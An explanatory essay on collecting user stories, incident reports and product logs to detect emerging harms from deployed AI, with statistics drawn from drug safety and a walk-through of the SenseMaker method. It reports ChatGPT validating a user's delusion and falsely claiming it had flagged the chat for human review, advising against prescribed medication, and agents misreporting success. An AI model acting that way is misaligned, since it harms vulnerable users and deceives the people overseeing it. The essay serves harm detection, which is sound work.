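# Collecting user stories at scale to detect emerging harms from deployed AI

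## Emerging harms and the channels that could reveal them

Developers test AI systems before release, and regulators and academics keep lists of the ways such systems could hurt people. Both practices depend on somebody thinking of the harm in advance. Once a chatbot or a hiring tool is in daily use, people run into problems that nobody listed, and at first the only evidence is what those people notice, say and type. Collecting user stories at scale is one proposal for finding that evidence early. It involves asking many people for short accounts of specific experiences, letting them interpret their own accounts, and looking for patterns. It is not yet known whether this finds harms that incident databases and usage data miss, and much of the experience with story-based methods comes from outside AI.

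A harm from an AI system already in use is emerging if it has no agreed name or category yet, or if people do not yet connect it with the system. Grief over a chatbot that a company has retired or changed had no category until recently. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to sort 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms and found about 8,500 about this grief, which had no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. Familiar problems caused by the system, such as loneliness or bad sleep, also count as emerging harms until people make the connection.

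A harm is no longer emerging once people have a word for it and start to look for it. 404 Media reported on a man named David whose friend had come to hold delusional beliefs during long exchanges with ChatGPT. David could not name or even describe what he was seeing until he heard others use the phrase "AI psychosis".

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. How a model will behave in a sensitive setting is a known unknown, and a regulator can commission a test of it. A use that nobody foresaw is an unknown unknown, which can't be tested for in advance and is discovered only if the people affected report it or someone searches the records without knowing exactly what to look for.

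### Three ways to miss a harm

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) observes that the public often fails to report harms from AI, and that developers have little incentive to publicise problems that expose them to legal or financial risk. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, adds that current products give users few ways to report that something has harmed them. Harms without a name are even less likely to be reported, since a person in David's position is unlikely to look for a form about something he cannot describe.

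Other harms are reported but then lost in categories made for something else. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident by a fixed list of harms: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Someone who has drifted away from all their friends might count under health, or at a stretch under communities, or not at all. Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, have a similar problem. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints against major AI companies in an FTC database meant to guide law enforcement, and sums them up as deceptive practices, poor service and sexual content. A complaint about a new kind of psychological harm could easily be mistaken for one about poor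 service.

Other harms appear in records that nobody examines. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts that OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it did not see how many disturbing conversations there were.

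The remedy depends on which of these has happened. A better classifier (a program that labels text automatically) can't detect a harm that people never mention to the chatbot, and adding a report button doesn't help when the harm is already in the logs.

The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, shows all three failures, one of them in an unusual form. Over about 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula on which the fate of the world depended. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes what Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found in the full transcript. After Brooks saw through the delusion, ChatGPT's replies repeatedly assured him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it had not done and had no way to do. A less persistent user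 might have stopped there, and there would have been no report.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself, several times, describing his psychological harm and quoting the conversations. The replies were largely generic, and some offered advice on personalisation settings. Adler also says that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but that their output was not connected to the rest of the company's safety process. This is a single, unusually well documented case.

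### Who collects, who speaks and who interprets

Three families of method could catch harms like these.

| Family | Who collects | Who speaks | Who interprets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-interpreted stories | A research team or public body that invites contributions | The person who had the experience, or a witness | The storyteller first; analysts then look for patterns across stories |
| Side-effect-style reporting | Usually a regulator or other central body | Anyone who suspects a harm and decides to report it | Analysts at the central body |
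| Product logs and feedback | The company that runs the product | Users, mostly without meaning to report anything | The company's staff and classifiers |

In the first family, the unit is the micro-narrative, a short account of one specific experience, from a few sentences to about two minutes of speech. Storytellers then interpret their own accounts by answering set questions, called signifiers, for instance by placing a mark on a line between two opposite descriptions. Cha gives a good argument for this self-interpretation, though in the context of auditing personalised AI rather than collecting stories. Cha argues that the output alone does not determine whether harm has occurred, because that depends on how the individual experiences and interprets it, and that a system that infers this from proxies may get it wrong.

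Side-effect-style reporting borrows from drug and vaccine safety. A central body publishes a form and waits for spontaneous reports, which people choose to send. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) explains that in VAERS, the US vaccine system, officials worry when they see an abnormally high number of reports of one event after one vaccine. Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a similar system for AI and know of no public version in mainstream use. It would matter who ran it, because a developer can fix the fault but may prefer to ignore it, while an outside body knows little beyond what the reports contain and has to rely on press attention or the law to get it fixed.

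Product logs, or telemetry, record how people use a product, including their conversations and whatever classifiers find in them. Companies also receive feedback within the product through ratings, report buttons and comments. Dai and colleagues stress that a collection of all chats leads to different insights than a collection of reports that people sent because something seemed wrong.

In an invented case, Ruth starts using a chatbot in January to plan her meals and soon tells it about her day. By March she has dropped out of a weekly dinner and no longer answers her friends' messages. No single conversation is alarming. The chatbot's replies are kind, and she enjoys them.

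Suppose a research team asks a chatbot user for a recent experience with an AI system that stayed with her. She talks for forty seconds about a Friday when she had her coat on to go out, then took it off because she would rather tell the chatbot about work. She doesn't need to see this as harm or have a theory about it. She marks the experience near the far end of a scale from "brought me closer to people" to "took me away from people", and if a few dozen other users have done the same, the team has a pattern to investigate. But the team has to invite her and think to include that scale, and she has to tell this story rather than one about meal plans. If she sees staying home as an improvement, the team will be misled if it relies on her interpretation.

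Ruth would have to believe that something was wrong, suspect the chatbot, and know where to write before she could fill in a side-effect form. Her sister is more likely to report the problem second-hand, but the form asks for the date of the event, and the change was gradual. Designers can deal with this. Dai and colleagues list reports about a longer run of interactions among the possible formats, and friends and family among the possible reporters. But if the form offers only "mental health" and "other" as categories, an analyst will need to reread the free text to discover that several sisters and flatmates have described the same thing.

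The company has two months of Ruth's timestamped messages, collected without any effort from her. It can see that her sessions grew from ten minutes to three hours, but it can't see that she has been missing dinner unless she mentions it. A self-harm classifier flags nothing in her messages. She occasionally presses the thumbs-up button, and on a usage chart she would appear very satisfied.

### Harms people can describe and harms they cannot see

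Ruth's story and her sister's report both require that somebody notice. Researchers use the term "experiential harms" for harms that users can recognise and describe themselves. *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for self-reported negative feelings, and distinguished these from pragmatic harms, which are measurable changes in people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour toward the group being stereotyped. Participants saw image search results with randomly assigned errors, some of which reinforced gender stereotypes, such as an oven wrongly detected in a photo of a woman. Those errors made people feel worse, women more than men, but hardly changed their beliefs, attitudes or behaviour in the short run. One kind of harm can therefore occur without the other, and a method that relies on what people say about their feelings will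 detect experiential harms much better than pragmatic ones.

Cha uses the term for harms that users can identify themselves and report feeling bad about, and points out that users can be late to recognize them. A user may enjoy a chatbot's culturally specific food recommendations for months, then find them reductive after learning more about stereotyping. Two people from the same demographic group may also interpret the same reply in opposite ways. A one-time survey will miss some of these changes and differences.

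Individual users cannot detect some harms. Dai and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a bank's loan algorithm that turns down financially healthy Black applicants at a higher rate than others. Each applicant sees only one refusal, which might have been fair. The discrimination appears only as a difference between groups, so an analyst needs many reports, and the demographic details of the people who sent them, to find it. Rowe and colleagues describe AI agents that fail at a task, or do something the user never approved, while confidently reporting success. They also note that people struggle to trace large social harms to a particular tool.

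People having delusions may be the last to recognize them. In March 2025, a mother in Utah complained to the FTC on behalf of her son, writing that he was having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication. Gizmodo obtained her complaint along with others but could not verify them. If hers was accurate, her son's own story about using ChatGPT might have been enthusiastic.

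### Coverage, bias, privacy and cost

A method's coverage is the range of people, uses and kinds of harm it can detect. Collecting more product logs will not fill the gaps that Rowe and colleagues identify in them: harms to third parties, anxieties about data practices, and the precautions people take outside the product.

A method is biased when what it registers differs systematically from what is happening among the people it covers. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Social media also favours faults that are easy to show and funny to share, which helped complaints about ChatGPT's flattering April 2025 update spread. Company data is biased too. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, expects AI companies to be more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. An analyst who knows the size and direction of a bias can sometimes correct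 for it, but has no data to correct for people the method doesn't cover.

Privacy concerns what information people disclose, knowingly or not, and who could learn it. One Reddit user in Rowe and colleagues' data had used a chatbot as a therapist and was still terrified of a leak after deleting the chats and the account. Channels also require money, staff time and effort from the people who speak. Cha warns that the work of explaining harm can fall most heavily on marginalised users, who may not benefit from it.

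### Finding a harm, counting it and proving its cause

A few good accounts can be enough to detect a signal, a pattern that suggests a possible new harm and justifies investigation but does not prove cause. Estimating frequency requires a denominator, the number of people or uses exposed. The 8,500 Reddit posts about grief cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many people lost a chatbot they were attached to or what share of them would post about it. Dai and colleagues draw the same conclusion about an analysis of posts on using ChatGPT for therapy and companionship. They found that the growth after a new model came out in May 2024 could be detected in near real time, but that the posts could not establish prevalence or cause.

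OpenAI can estimate rates because it knows how many users it has. According to the Pulitzer Center, the company disclosed in October 2025 that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, or 7 in every 10,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI has since said that the estimates are uncertain and may change significantly. Georgetown Law objects that OpenAI gave little detail on its method and that the company warned that future figures may not be comparable with these. Even a perfect count would not show whether chatbots caused these signs, since some people in any population of that size will show them in a given week, whether or not they use a chatbot.

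Showing cause requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Wang and colleagues obtained one by assigning their search errors at random, but nobody has such a comparison for Ruth. The chatbot may have drawn her away from her friends, or the friendships may already have been failing and she turned to the chatbot for company. The dates in her logs, set beside her own account, might make one version more plausible. To settle the matter for people like her, researchers would first need some reason to measure friendships, and would then have to compare users with similar people who did not use the chatbot, ideally by assigning access at random.

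## What can be inferred from reports alone

A regulator or research team that collects reports doesn't know how many people had a problem and didn't report it, and it may not know how many people use the product. It can still use simple arithmetic to calculate the chance that a harm will show up in the reports at all, and statistical tests to identify products or groups of users with a disproportionate number of reports. But these tests count reports of a harm that somebody has already named, so they are poorly suited to finding new kinds of harm.

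### How many reports to expect

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users and harms 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100 people, in a particular way. If 5% of those people send a report, a regulator can expect 5 reports on average. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare and independent events, the chance of at least 3 reports is about 87.5%. In drug safety, 3 reports is a common minimum before analysts look into a pattern. The 5% is only an assumption, though under-reporting of drug side effects is well documented.

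Suppose a research team picks 2,000 users at random and asks each for one story. If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 users, the team has about an 18% chance of hearing about it even once, assuming that anyone who suffered it would choose to tell that story over any other. To expect 5 such stories, the team would have to ask 50,000 people. For a harm that affects 1 in 100 users, the sample of 2,000 should yield about 20 stories.

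| Channel | Expected number if the harm strikes 1 in 10,000 | Expected number if the harm strikes 1 in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports from 1,000,000 users, if 5% of those harmed report | 5 | 500 |
| Reports from 1,000,000 users, if 0.01% of those harmed report | 0.01 | 1 |
| Stories from 2,000 users sampled at random | 0.2 | 20 |

A rarer harm reduces both the reports and the stories by the same factor, so rarity alone doesn't determine which channel collects more. With these numbers, the reporting channel collects more whenever over 0.2% of the people harmed send a report. A sample of ordinary size will probably miss a rare harm altogether, so detecting one requires a channel open to everyone and a harm striking enough that people use it. The sample is most useful for a common harm that almost nobody would think to report, like Ruth's drift away from her friends. If such a harm affects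 10,000 people and 1 in 10,000 writes in, the regulator receives one letter, while the sample includes 20 of the people affected.

*Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* builds a similar model for medicines, linking exposures, harmful episodes and reports. It assumes that each episode leads to at most one report and that each reported episode really happened. Duplicates break the first assumption, and misdiagnoses break the second. The first would also fail if fifty readers reported the same widely shared chatbot story to the regulator.

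### Harms that would have happened anyway

Some of the people who report a problem would have had it without the product. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends calculating the probability of seeing the observed number of cases by coincidence, given how common the event is without the drug and how many people took it. Analysts can then repeat the calculation with the number of cases multiplied by up to ten, to allow for under-reporting. If one person in a million would have the event over the period without the drug, a million users would produce one case on average, and the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. Five reports would therefore be hard to attribute to coincidence, even before allowing for unreported cases.

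This works badly for common harms. Suppose that 10% of people would lose touch with their friends in a given year without the chatbot, and that the chatbot raises this to 11%. Among a million users, 100,000 would have lost touch anyway, so coincidence could easily account for 500 reports. The random sample isn't much better. It should contain 220 people who lost touch instead of 200, but the count in a sample of this size often varies by 13 or more in either direction by chance. The team would need something in the stories that connects the event to the product, such as Ruth taking her coat off because she would rather talk to the chatbot.

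*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes how analysts divide the number of reports by the estimated number of people exposed and compare the result with the background rate. The paper calls this a rough proxy at best, because sales figures are a poor guide to exposure, and publicity and lawsuits can bring in extra reports. It also advises taking the background rate from similar patients, such as other diabetics for a diabetes drug. A companion chatbot's users may have been lonelier than average before they started using it, in which case comparing them with the general population would make the product look worse than it is.

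### Comparing reports with other reports

Often nobody has a usable figure for exposure. Disproportionality analysis, the standard statistic of drug safety, gets round this by comparing the reports about one product with the reports about all the others. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, set out the usual calculation, which starts from a table of two rows and two columns. Here is an invented example:

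| | Reports that mention the harm | Other reports | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product A | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other products | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |

The harm appears in 20 of 400 reports on product A, or 5%, and in 50 of 5,000 reports on everything else, or 1%. The proportional reporting ratio is the first percentage divided by the second, which is 5. The most common thresholds are a ratio of at least 2, at least 3 reports, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and here it is about 43, so product A is well above all three thresholds.

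A ratio of 5 doesn't mean that product A is five times as dangerous. The calculation doesn't include the number of users, so the result would be the same whether product A had ten thousand or ten million. Cutroneo and colleagues cite studies that compared these ratios with proper risk estimates and found only a weak to moderate correlation. They treat the ratio as a first screen, after which someone with clinical knowledge must read the reports.

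The ratio also depends on what else people are complaining about. If product A raises its prices and 1,600 customers complain, the harm appears in 20 of 2,000 reports. The ratio falls to 1 and the signal disappears, although just as many people are being hurt. Drug safety specialists call this masking. Publicity can have the opposite effect. After a manufacturer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, reports of muscle breakdown rose for other drugs in the same class.

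The choice of comparison is a more serious problem for AI. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart. The signal may be clear when the drug is compared with all other drugs but disappear when it is compared with other cancer drugs, because many of those damage the heart too. If every major chatbot draws some users away from their friends, a database of chatbot complaints will show nothing unusual about any of them. An analyst would need to compare them with quite different products, and it isn't obvious which ones would be suitable.

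### The harm needs a code first

To fill in the table, somebody had to read 5,400 reports and decide which mentioned the harm. In drug safety, staff code each report by assigning it terms from a fixed medical vocabulary called MedDRA. Dupuch, Dupuch and colleagues (2014), in *Exploitation of semantic methods to cluster pharmacovigilance terms*, explain that international boards of experts also group related terms by hand, one group per safety topic. One version of the vocabulary had 84 such groups and still lacked several important topics. Courtot, Brinkman and Ruttenberg (2014), in *The Logic of Surveillance Guidelines*, write that applying diagnostic guidelines to vaccine reports by hand is slow, expensive and prone to logical errors.

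Once every report has its codes, a computer can calculate the ratio for every combination of product and code. This lets analysts find an unexpected link between a product and a familiar problem, but not a kind of harm that the vocabulary has no term for.

Suppose that the harm in the example is new and that staff file all 70 reports of it under "poor service", which already accounts for 30% of the other complaints about every product. This raises Product A's count under that heading from 114 to 134 of its 400 reports, or 33.5%. The other products' count rises from 1,485 to 1,535 of 5,000, or 30.7%. Product A's share is then about 1.1 times that of the other products, a difference too small to prompt anyone to investigate.

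Careless coding weakens the evidence even when the right code exists. If staff miss half of the real cases for every product, the ratio stays at 5 but rests on fewer reports. If they code every real case correctly but also wrongly apply the code to 2% of unrelated reports, the ratio drops to about 2.3. Hammad and colleagues note more generally that random misclassification tends to weaken a real association.

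An agency can recode old reports once a harm has a name, provided it kept the original text and lets people read it. Outsiders can download the coded fields in the US drug database, but the free-text accounts are not public because they contain sensitive details about patients. Researchers may have to file a freedom of information request to see them.

### Testing which users suffer most

Reports can also show that a product hurts some users more than others. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If women over 65 make up 20% of users and send 35% of the reports, they send 1.75 times their share. This comparison requires knowing the make-up of the user base, but not what percentage of harmed people report.

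Of course, a group could send more reports simply because its members complain more readily, or complain about things that didn't happen. Dai and colleagues handle this with the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. It would equal the reporting rate if every report were genuine and nobody reported twice. Suppose that this ratio is at most b times as high in any group as it is among users in general. If a group then sends at least β times its share of reports, its relative risk (RR), meaning how often its members suffer the harm compared with the average user, has a lower limit:

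RR ≥ β / b

Members of the group send at least β times as many reports per head as the average user. Differences in reporting can explain at most a factor of b, so differences in harm must explain the rest. With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, which means the group suffers the harm at least 40% more often than average.

Reports arrive one at a time, and somebody who runs an ordinary statistical test after each new report will sooner or later get a false alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which stay valid however often one looks. The version that they found most practical works like a series of bets. For each group, the analyst starts with one unit of pretend money and bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds are fair if the group's share of reports is exactly β times its share of users. After report number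 t, the money W is

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(xₜ − βq))

Here q is the group's share of users, and xₜ is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't. The size of the bet, λₜ, lies between 0 and 1, and the algorithm sets it from earlier reports. The analyst flags the group when W exceeds the number of groups divided by α, where α is the chance of a false alarm that the analyst is willing to accept over the whole life of the test. (The paper writes the same rule in logarithms, so that the evidence adds up instead of multiplying.)

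If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, then βq is 0.2. With the bet fixed at 0.5 for simplicity, each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends exactly 20% of the reports, gains and losses cancel out on average. With 29 groups and α at 0.1, the threshold is 290, and the chance of ever reaching it by luck is at most 1 in 290. If the group sends half of all reports, the money passes 290 after about 50 reports in total. Testing twice as many groups would add only about six more, so including groups on a hunch adds little delay.

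The weak point is b, which nobody can work out from the reports. Dai and colleagues examined it using 2019 data on mortgage applications to three large US lenders, which showed them which financially healthy applicants had been rejected. They simulated complaints from rejected applicants in three ways. The true b was 1.4 when the applicants with the healthiest finances complained most, 2.3 when everyone complained, and 2.7 when those with the worst finances complained most. With b at 2.7, a β of 1.75 guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.65, which is not evidence of extra harm.

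However, the test did better than its guarantee. The groups that the betting version flagged first had true relative risks that averaged between 1.65 and 1.98, depending on the settings. Speed was more of a problem, because the betting version needed about 400 to 640 complaints at a β of 1.2 and 4,600 to 16,400 at a β of 1.8. A database for a small product might never collect that many.

### The myocarditis replay

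Dai and colleagues also replayed real reports from VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system, to see how soon their tests would have raised an alarm about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2, which assumes that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate for all reports.

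All three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The fastest needed 34 reports and would have flagged them on 22 February 2021, although its error guarantee is only approximate. The betting version needed 61 reports and the slowest version 69, which it would have reached on 28 March. The order in which the reports arrived seems to have helped. When Dai and colleagues randomly shuffled the reports 100 times, the slowest version flagged a group within the first 100 reports in only about 20 of the runs, and the betting version in about 80.

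These are small numbers for such a specific finding, but they count only reports of myocarditis, because Dai and colleagues first searched the database for that word. They acknowledge that somebody running the system in 2021 would have needed a reason to search for it, and suggest that the case studies doctors published early that year could have provided one. The system would therefore have raised the alarm on 22 February only if somebody had already been tracking myocarditis. In their paper on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues likewise describe how doctors noticed that myocarditis seemed common after vaccination, and researchers later used the VAERS reports to work out that the risk fell mainly on young men.

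The doctors had advantages that are missing in Ruth's case. Myocarditis already had a name and a way to diagnose it, and a hospital doctor might see several patients within weeks. Ruth hasn't consulted anyone, and a therapist who did see her would probably blame her friendships or her mood.

Reports can show differences between groups only if the form also asks which group each person belongs to. Dai and colleagues would have liked to test for differences by race, but the VAERS reports didn't include it. If a form for chatbot harms doesn't ask how many hours a day people use the product, the reports can't show whether the heaviest users suffer most.

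### Do open stories avoid the problem?

Letting people tell their stories without categories solves the problem of the form, because Ruth can describe her Friday evening without choosing a code and nobody has to predict what she will say. But the 2,000 stories remain separate until a person or program decides that some of them, such as Ruth's evening at home and a stranger's skipped choir practice, are the same kind of thing.

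*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is the best available test of whether a program can do this. The researchers collected 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on ChatGPT's main Reddit forum. Their software converted each post into numbers representing its meaning. A neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learned recurring features without a preset list, and a language model briefly described each one. For their monitoring system, they had the network learn 64 features from the first 16 weeks of posts. The system learned a new set whenever the old one stopped describing new posts well, which happened three times.

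One of the features from March 2023 was about using ChatGPT as a therapist. Nobody had set the software to look for that, so the open approach can produce a relevant category by itself. The researchers then tested whether posts about therapy were becoming more frequent, and the earliest alert came on 29 October 2024, about six months before ChatGPT's flattering update made the news.

The test never raised an alert with the original features from March 2023, however, even when it monitored only therapy. Dai and colleagues think the original therapy feature was too weak or didn't fit the way people later wrote about the subject, and conclude that "the bottleneck is the representation". Among the features the software learned in September 2023, one for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time as the successful therapy feature. But probably no one in 2024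 would have seen growing gratitude as a reason to investigate.

The researchers also picked the therapy features by hand years later, when they knew that therapy mattered. This is a milder form of the myocarditis problem. A team working at the time could have watched all 64 features instead. Monitoring more features typically delayed the strong alerts by only a few weeks, but the team would then have had to judge every alert about anything that was becoming more popular. An increase in posts about therapy isn't a harm in itself, and about 20% of these posts also told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

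The number of reports also matters. The forum had 2,253 posts about therapy. A sample of 2,000 stories would contain about 20 on a harm that affects 1 in 100 users, and a program could easily merge them into a larger group about daily routines. When Dai and colleagues analysed all three years of posts in hindsight, they dropped five features because very few posts matched them. That makes sense for describing a forum, but a rare new harm would also match very few posts.

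Programs that group reports automatically can also find groups that have little to do with the product. *A cluster analysis of serious adverse event reports after human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination* applied automatic grouping to Danish reports about girls and young women, after some people suspected that the vaccine caused a new syndrome. Headache, dizziness and fatigue were prominent in all four groups it produced, but these are common complaints among young women anyway. One group probably formed because attention from doctors and the media to two particular conditions led people to report matching symptoms. The researchers found little support for a new syndrome, though they might have concluded the opposite if they had looked only at how neatly the reports fell into groups.

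Analysts who derive a category from a set of reports should test it on reports that arrive afterwards. A group of stories that stood out by chance is unlikely to keep growing. The Reddit system applies this test by comparing the frequency of new posts with the frequency before monitoring began. The test can't rule out publicity as the cause of an increase, since a news story can prompt similar reports for months.

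Storytellers can also do some of the sorting themselves, as Ruth does when she marks her story on a scale. The team then doesn't need a program to infer from a coat and a cancelled dinner that the chatbot took her away from people. But the team still has to decide in advance what the scale measures. If it had asked only whether the chatbot's answers were accurate, Ruth's mark would have shown that she was very pleased with them, but not that she was seeing less of other people.

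## Self-interpreted stories: the SenseMaker method and its field studies

Ruth's scale is a simple version of a tool from SenseMaker, a method for collecting self-interpreted stories that comes with its own software. David Snowden founded Cognitive Edge, the company behind SenseMaker. Aid agencies have used the method to study water supplies, farming and child marriage, among other things.

*Making Sense of Complexity* (Van der Merwe, Biggs and colleagues, 2019) explains the method to researchers who are considering it. Snowden is a co-author, another co-author works for his company, and three more sell advice on SenseMaker. Their involvement makes the paper a good guide to how the method works, but a less neutral source on its effectiveness.

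### From a story to a set of numbers

A SenseMaker study starts with an open question, called the prompt. It should invite both good and bad experiences and ask about a particular event, since people tend to answer general questions with platitudes. *The Learning Power of Listening*, a practical guide for aid organisations by Guijt, Gottret and colleagues, advises making the prompt broad enough for people to choose what matters to them but narrow enough to keep them on the subject. After telling the story, the storyteller gives it a title, which analysts use as a label. Choosing a title also makes the storyteller think about what the story is about.

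One kind of signifier is the dyad, a line between two opposites like the one Ruth marked. Both ends should sound equally good, equally bad or neutral, so that people can't guess which answer the researchers want. One way to do this is to put too much of a quality at one end and too little at the other. Ruth's original scale, from "brought me closer to people" to "took me away from people", breaks this rule because the second end is obviously the bad one.

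A triad is a triangle with a different idea at each corner. An example in the paper has "finish on time", "stick to budget" and "ensure quality". Someone whose team rushed a job would put the mark near "finish on time", and a little closer to "stick to budget" than to "ensure quality" if money also mattered. The mark becomes three numbers, one for each corner. With an equilateral triangle, the number for corner A is

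a = 100 × d / h

where d is the distance from the mark to the side opposite A, and h is the height of the triangle. A mark exactly on corner A gives 100, 0 and 0. A mark halfway along one side gives 50, 50 and 0, and a mark in the centre gives about 33 for each corner. The three distances in an equilateral triangle always add up to its height, so the three numbers always add up to 100.

A triad therefore records proportions, not amounts. Someone who got a lot of information, company and free time from a chatbot would mark the centre, and so would someone who got very little of each. Because the three numbers have a fixed total, at least one must fall when another rises, so the corners tend to be negatively correlated whatever people think. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn about this and suggest using a geometric mean to find the centre of the marks. Averages can still mislead. If half the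 storytellers choose one corner and half choose another, the average lies midway between them, where nobody put a mark.

Stones are named markers that the storyteller places on a canvas, usually one with two axes. Chatbot users might place stones for "my partner", "a friend", "my doctor" and "the chatbot" according to how much they told each one and how much it helped. People can compare more than three things this way, but some find it difficult.

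Finally, multiple-choice questions cover details such as the storyteller's age and gender and the emotion that goes with the story. One useful question is how often this sort of thing happens. In one study, 20 stories described incidents that had never happened before, and Van der Merwe and colleagues say the question was especially good for picking up early signs of change among these stories. A team looking for emerging harms from AI could easily add it.

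### An invented study of chatbot users

Suppose 600 chatbot users, including Ruth, respond to the prompt "Think of a recent time with an AI system that has stayed with you. What happened?" They then answer one triad and one dyad.

The triad asks what the AI system gave them in the story, and its corners are "information", "time saved" and "company". All three sound pleasant. The dyad asks whom they relied on, from "only other people" at 0 to "only the AI system" at 100. Both ends are exaggerated, and neither is obviously the wrong answer. Here are six of the results:

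| Title of story | Information | Time saved | Company | Reliance on the AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risotto for six | 70 | 25 | 5 | 40 |
| The tax form | 45 | 50 | 5 | 75 |
| Letter to my landlord | 30 | 65 | 5 | 55 |
| Coat on, coat off | 5 | 10 | 85 | 95 |
| No choir tonight | 10 | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Night feed | 5 | 5 | 90 | 85 |

Most of the 600 marks lie along the side of the triangle between "information" and "time saved". Eighteen are close to the "company" corner and also score above 80 on the dyad. An analyst would read those 18 stories first. One of them, "Night feed", is by the mother of a newborn, who wanted somebody to talk to at four in the morning, which isn't alarming. But in 11 of the 18, including Ruth's, the person had dropped a plan to see other people.

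The analyst now has a signal. The numbers were useful only for choosing which stories to read, and the analyst learned about the cancelled dinners from the text. Neither question was about whether the evening was good for Ruth, so her answers are less likely to mislead the team if she sees staying home as an improvement.

Guijt and colleagues recommend moving back and forth between the overall pattern and the individual stories in this way, and they treat outliers as possible early signs of a threat or an opportunity. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest looking over the whole dataset before turning to the questions that prompted the study. They say the team should then check any hunch against the other signifiers and the texts, and discuss it with the storytellers. They also warn against dipping into the stories at random, because a vivid one can colour the analyst's view of the rest.

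The analyst should also look for cancelled plans among the other 582 stories. Somebody who skipped a party to finish a report with a chatbot's help would probably have marked "time saved". If cancelled plans are just as common in those stories, their link with company is weaker than it looked.

The cluster would not have appeared if the third corner had been "money saved". Ruth might then have put her mark in the middle because nowhere else fit better. Some studies let people tick "not applicable" instead, and an analyst could read those stories early because the researchers' questions didn't fit them.

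Van der Merwe and colleagues relay the advice to collect at least 200 stories for a basic level of confidence. That is a small sample for finding a new harm. If a harm has affected 1 in 100 users, a random sample of 200 has at least a 13% chance of containing no story about it, and at most about a one in three chance of containing three or more. Two hundred stories can show what most experiences are like, but finding a small cluster such as Ruth's requires many more.

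The paper also states that the method is suited to exploring meanings and relationships, not to measuring or drawing conclusions about cause. The 11 stories are 1.8% of the total, but that isn't an estimate of the share of chatbot users who are dropping their friends, because each person chose one experience out of many. However, the paper lists "measuring impact" among the method's documented uses, so some people who use the method have evidently been less cautious.

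### Snowden's case for self-interpretation

In most interview research, a researcher transcribes what people said and tags it according to some theory. In computer analysis, a program looks for patterns in the text. *Whose voice?* (2013), a blog post from Snowden's firm, now called the Cynefin Company, objects that people can lose ownership of their experiences when others interpret them. With SenseMaker, people interpret their own stories first, and experts can add their interpretations afterwards.

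Snowden places the main meaning in the marks, so people can contribute while keeping the story itself private. This might suit somebody who is ashamed of what they told a chatbot. People can also record a story in their own dialect, and the team needs a translation only when it wants to explain a pattern. However, private stories are of little use for finding an unfamiliar harm. If all 18 people near the "company" corner had withheld their stories, the analyst could not have distinguished the cancelled dinners from the night feeds.

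Snowden also argued in 2013 that the meaning of language changes with context in ways too subtle for an algorithm to follow. Language models have greatly weakened this argument, but even a perfect reader can't recover what the storyteller left out. If Ruth never mentions whether she relied on anyone else that evening, the team will learn more about it by asking her than by analyzing her text.

The Cynefin Company's *Describe don’t evaluate* (2015) adds that people notice less once they start to judge. It reports that the firm compared experts' interpretations with the storytellers' own and found that the experts' were generally "instrumentalist" and the storytellers' descriptive. If this held up, it would be important, because an expert looking for known harms might overlook a new one. But the post gives no figures and doesn't explain how the firm made the comparison, so it is very weak evidence.

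Somebody still has to design the triangle, just as somebody chose Ruth's scale. *Whose voice?* acknowledges this, explaining that the firm turns the researcher's theory into triads. An unforeseen harm can still appear in the story, but it may not show up in the numbers. Self-interpretation therefore reduces the researcher's influence on how each story is read, but not on how the triads are designed.

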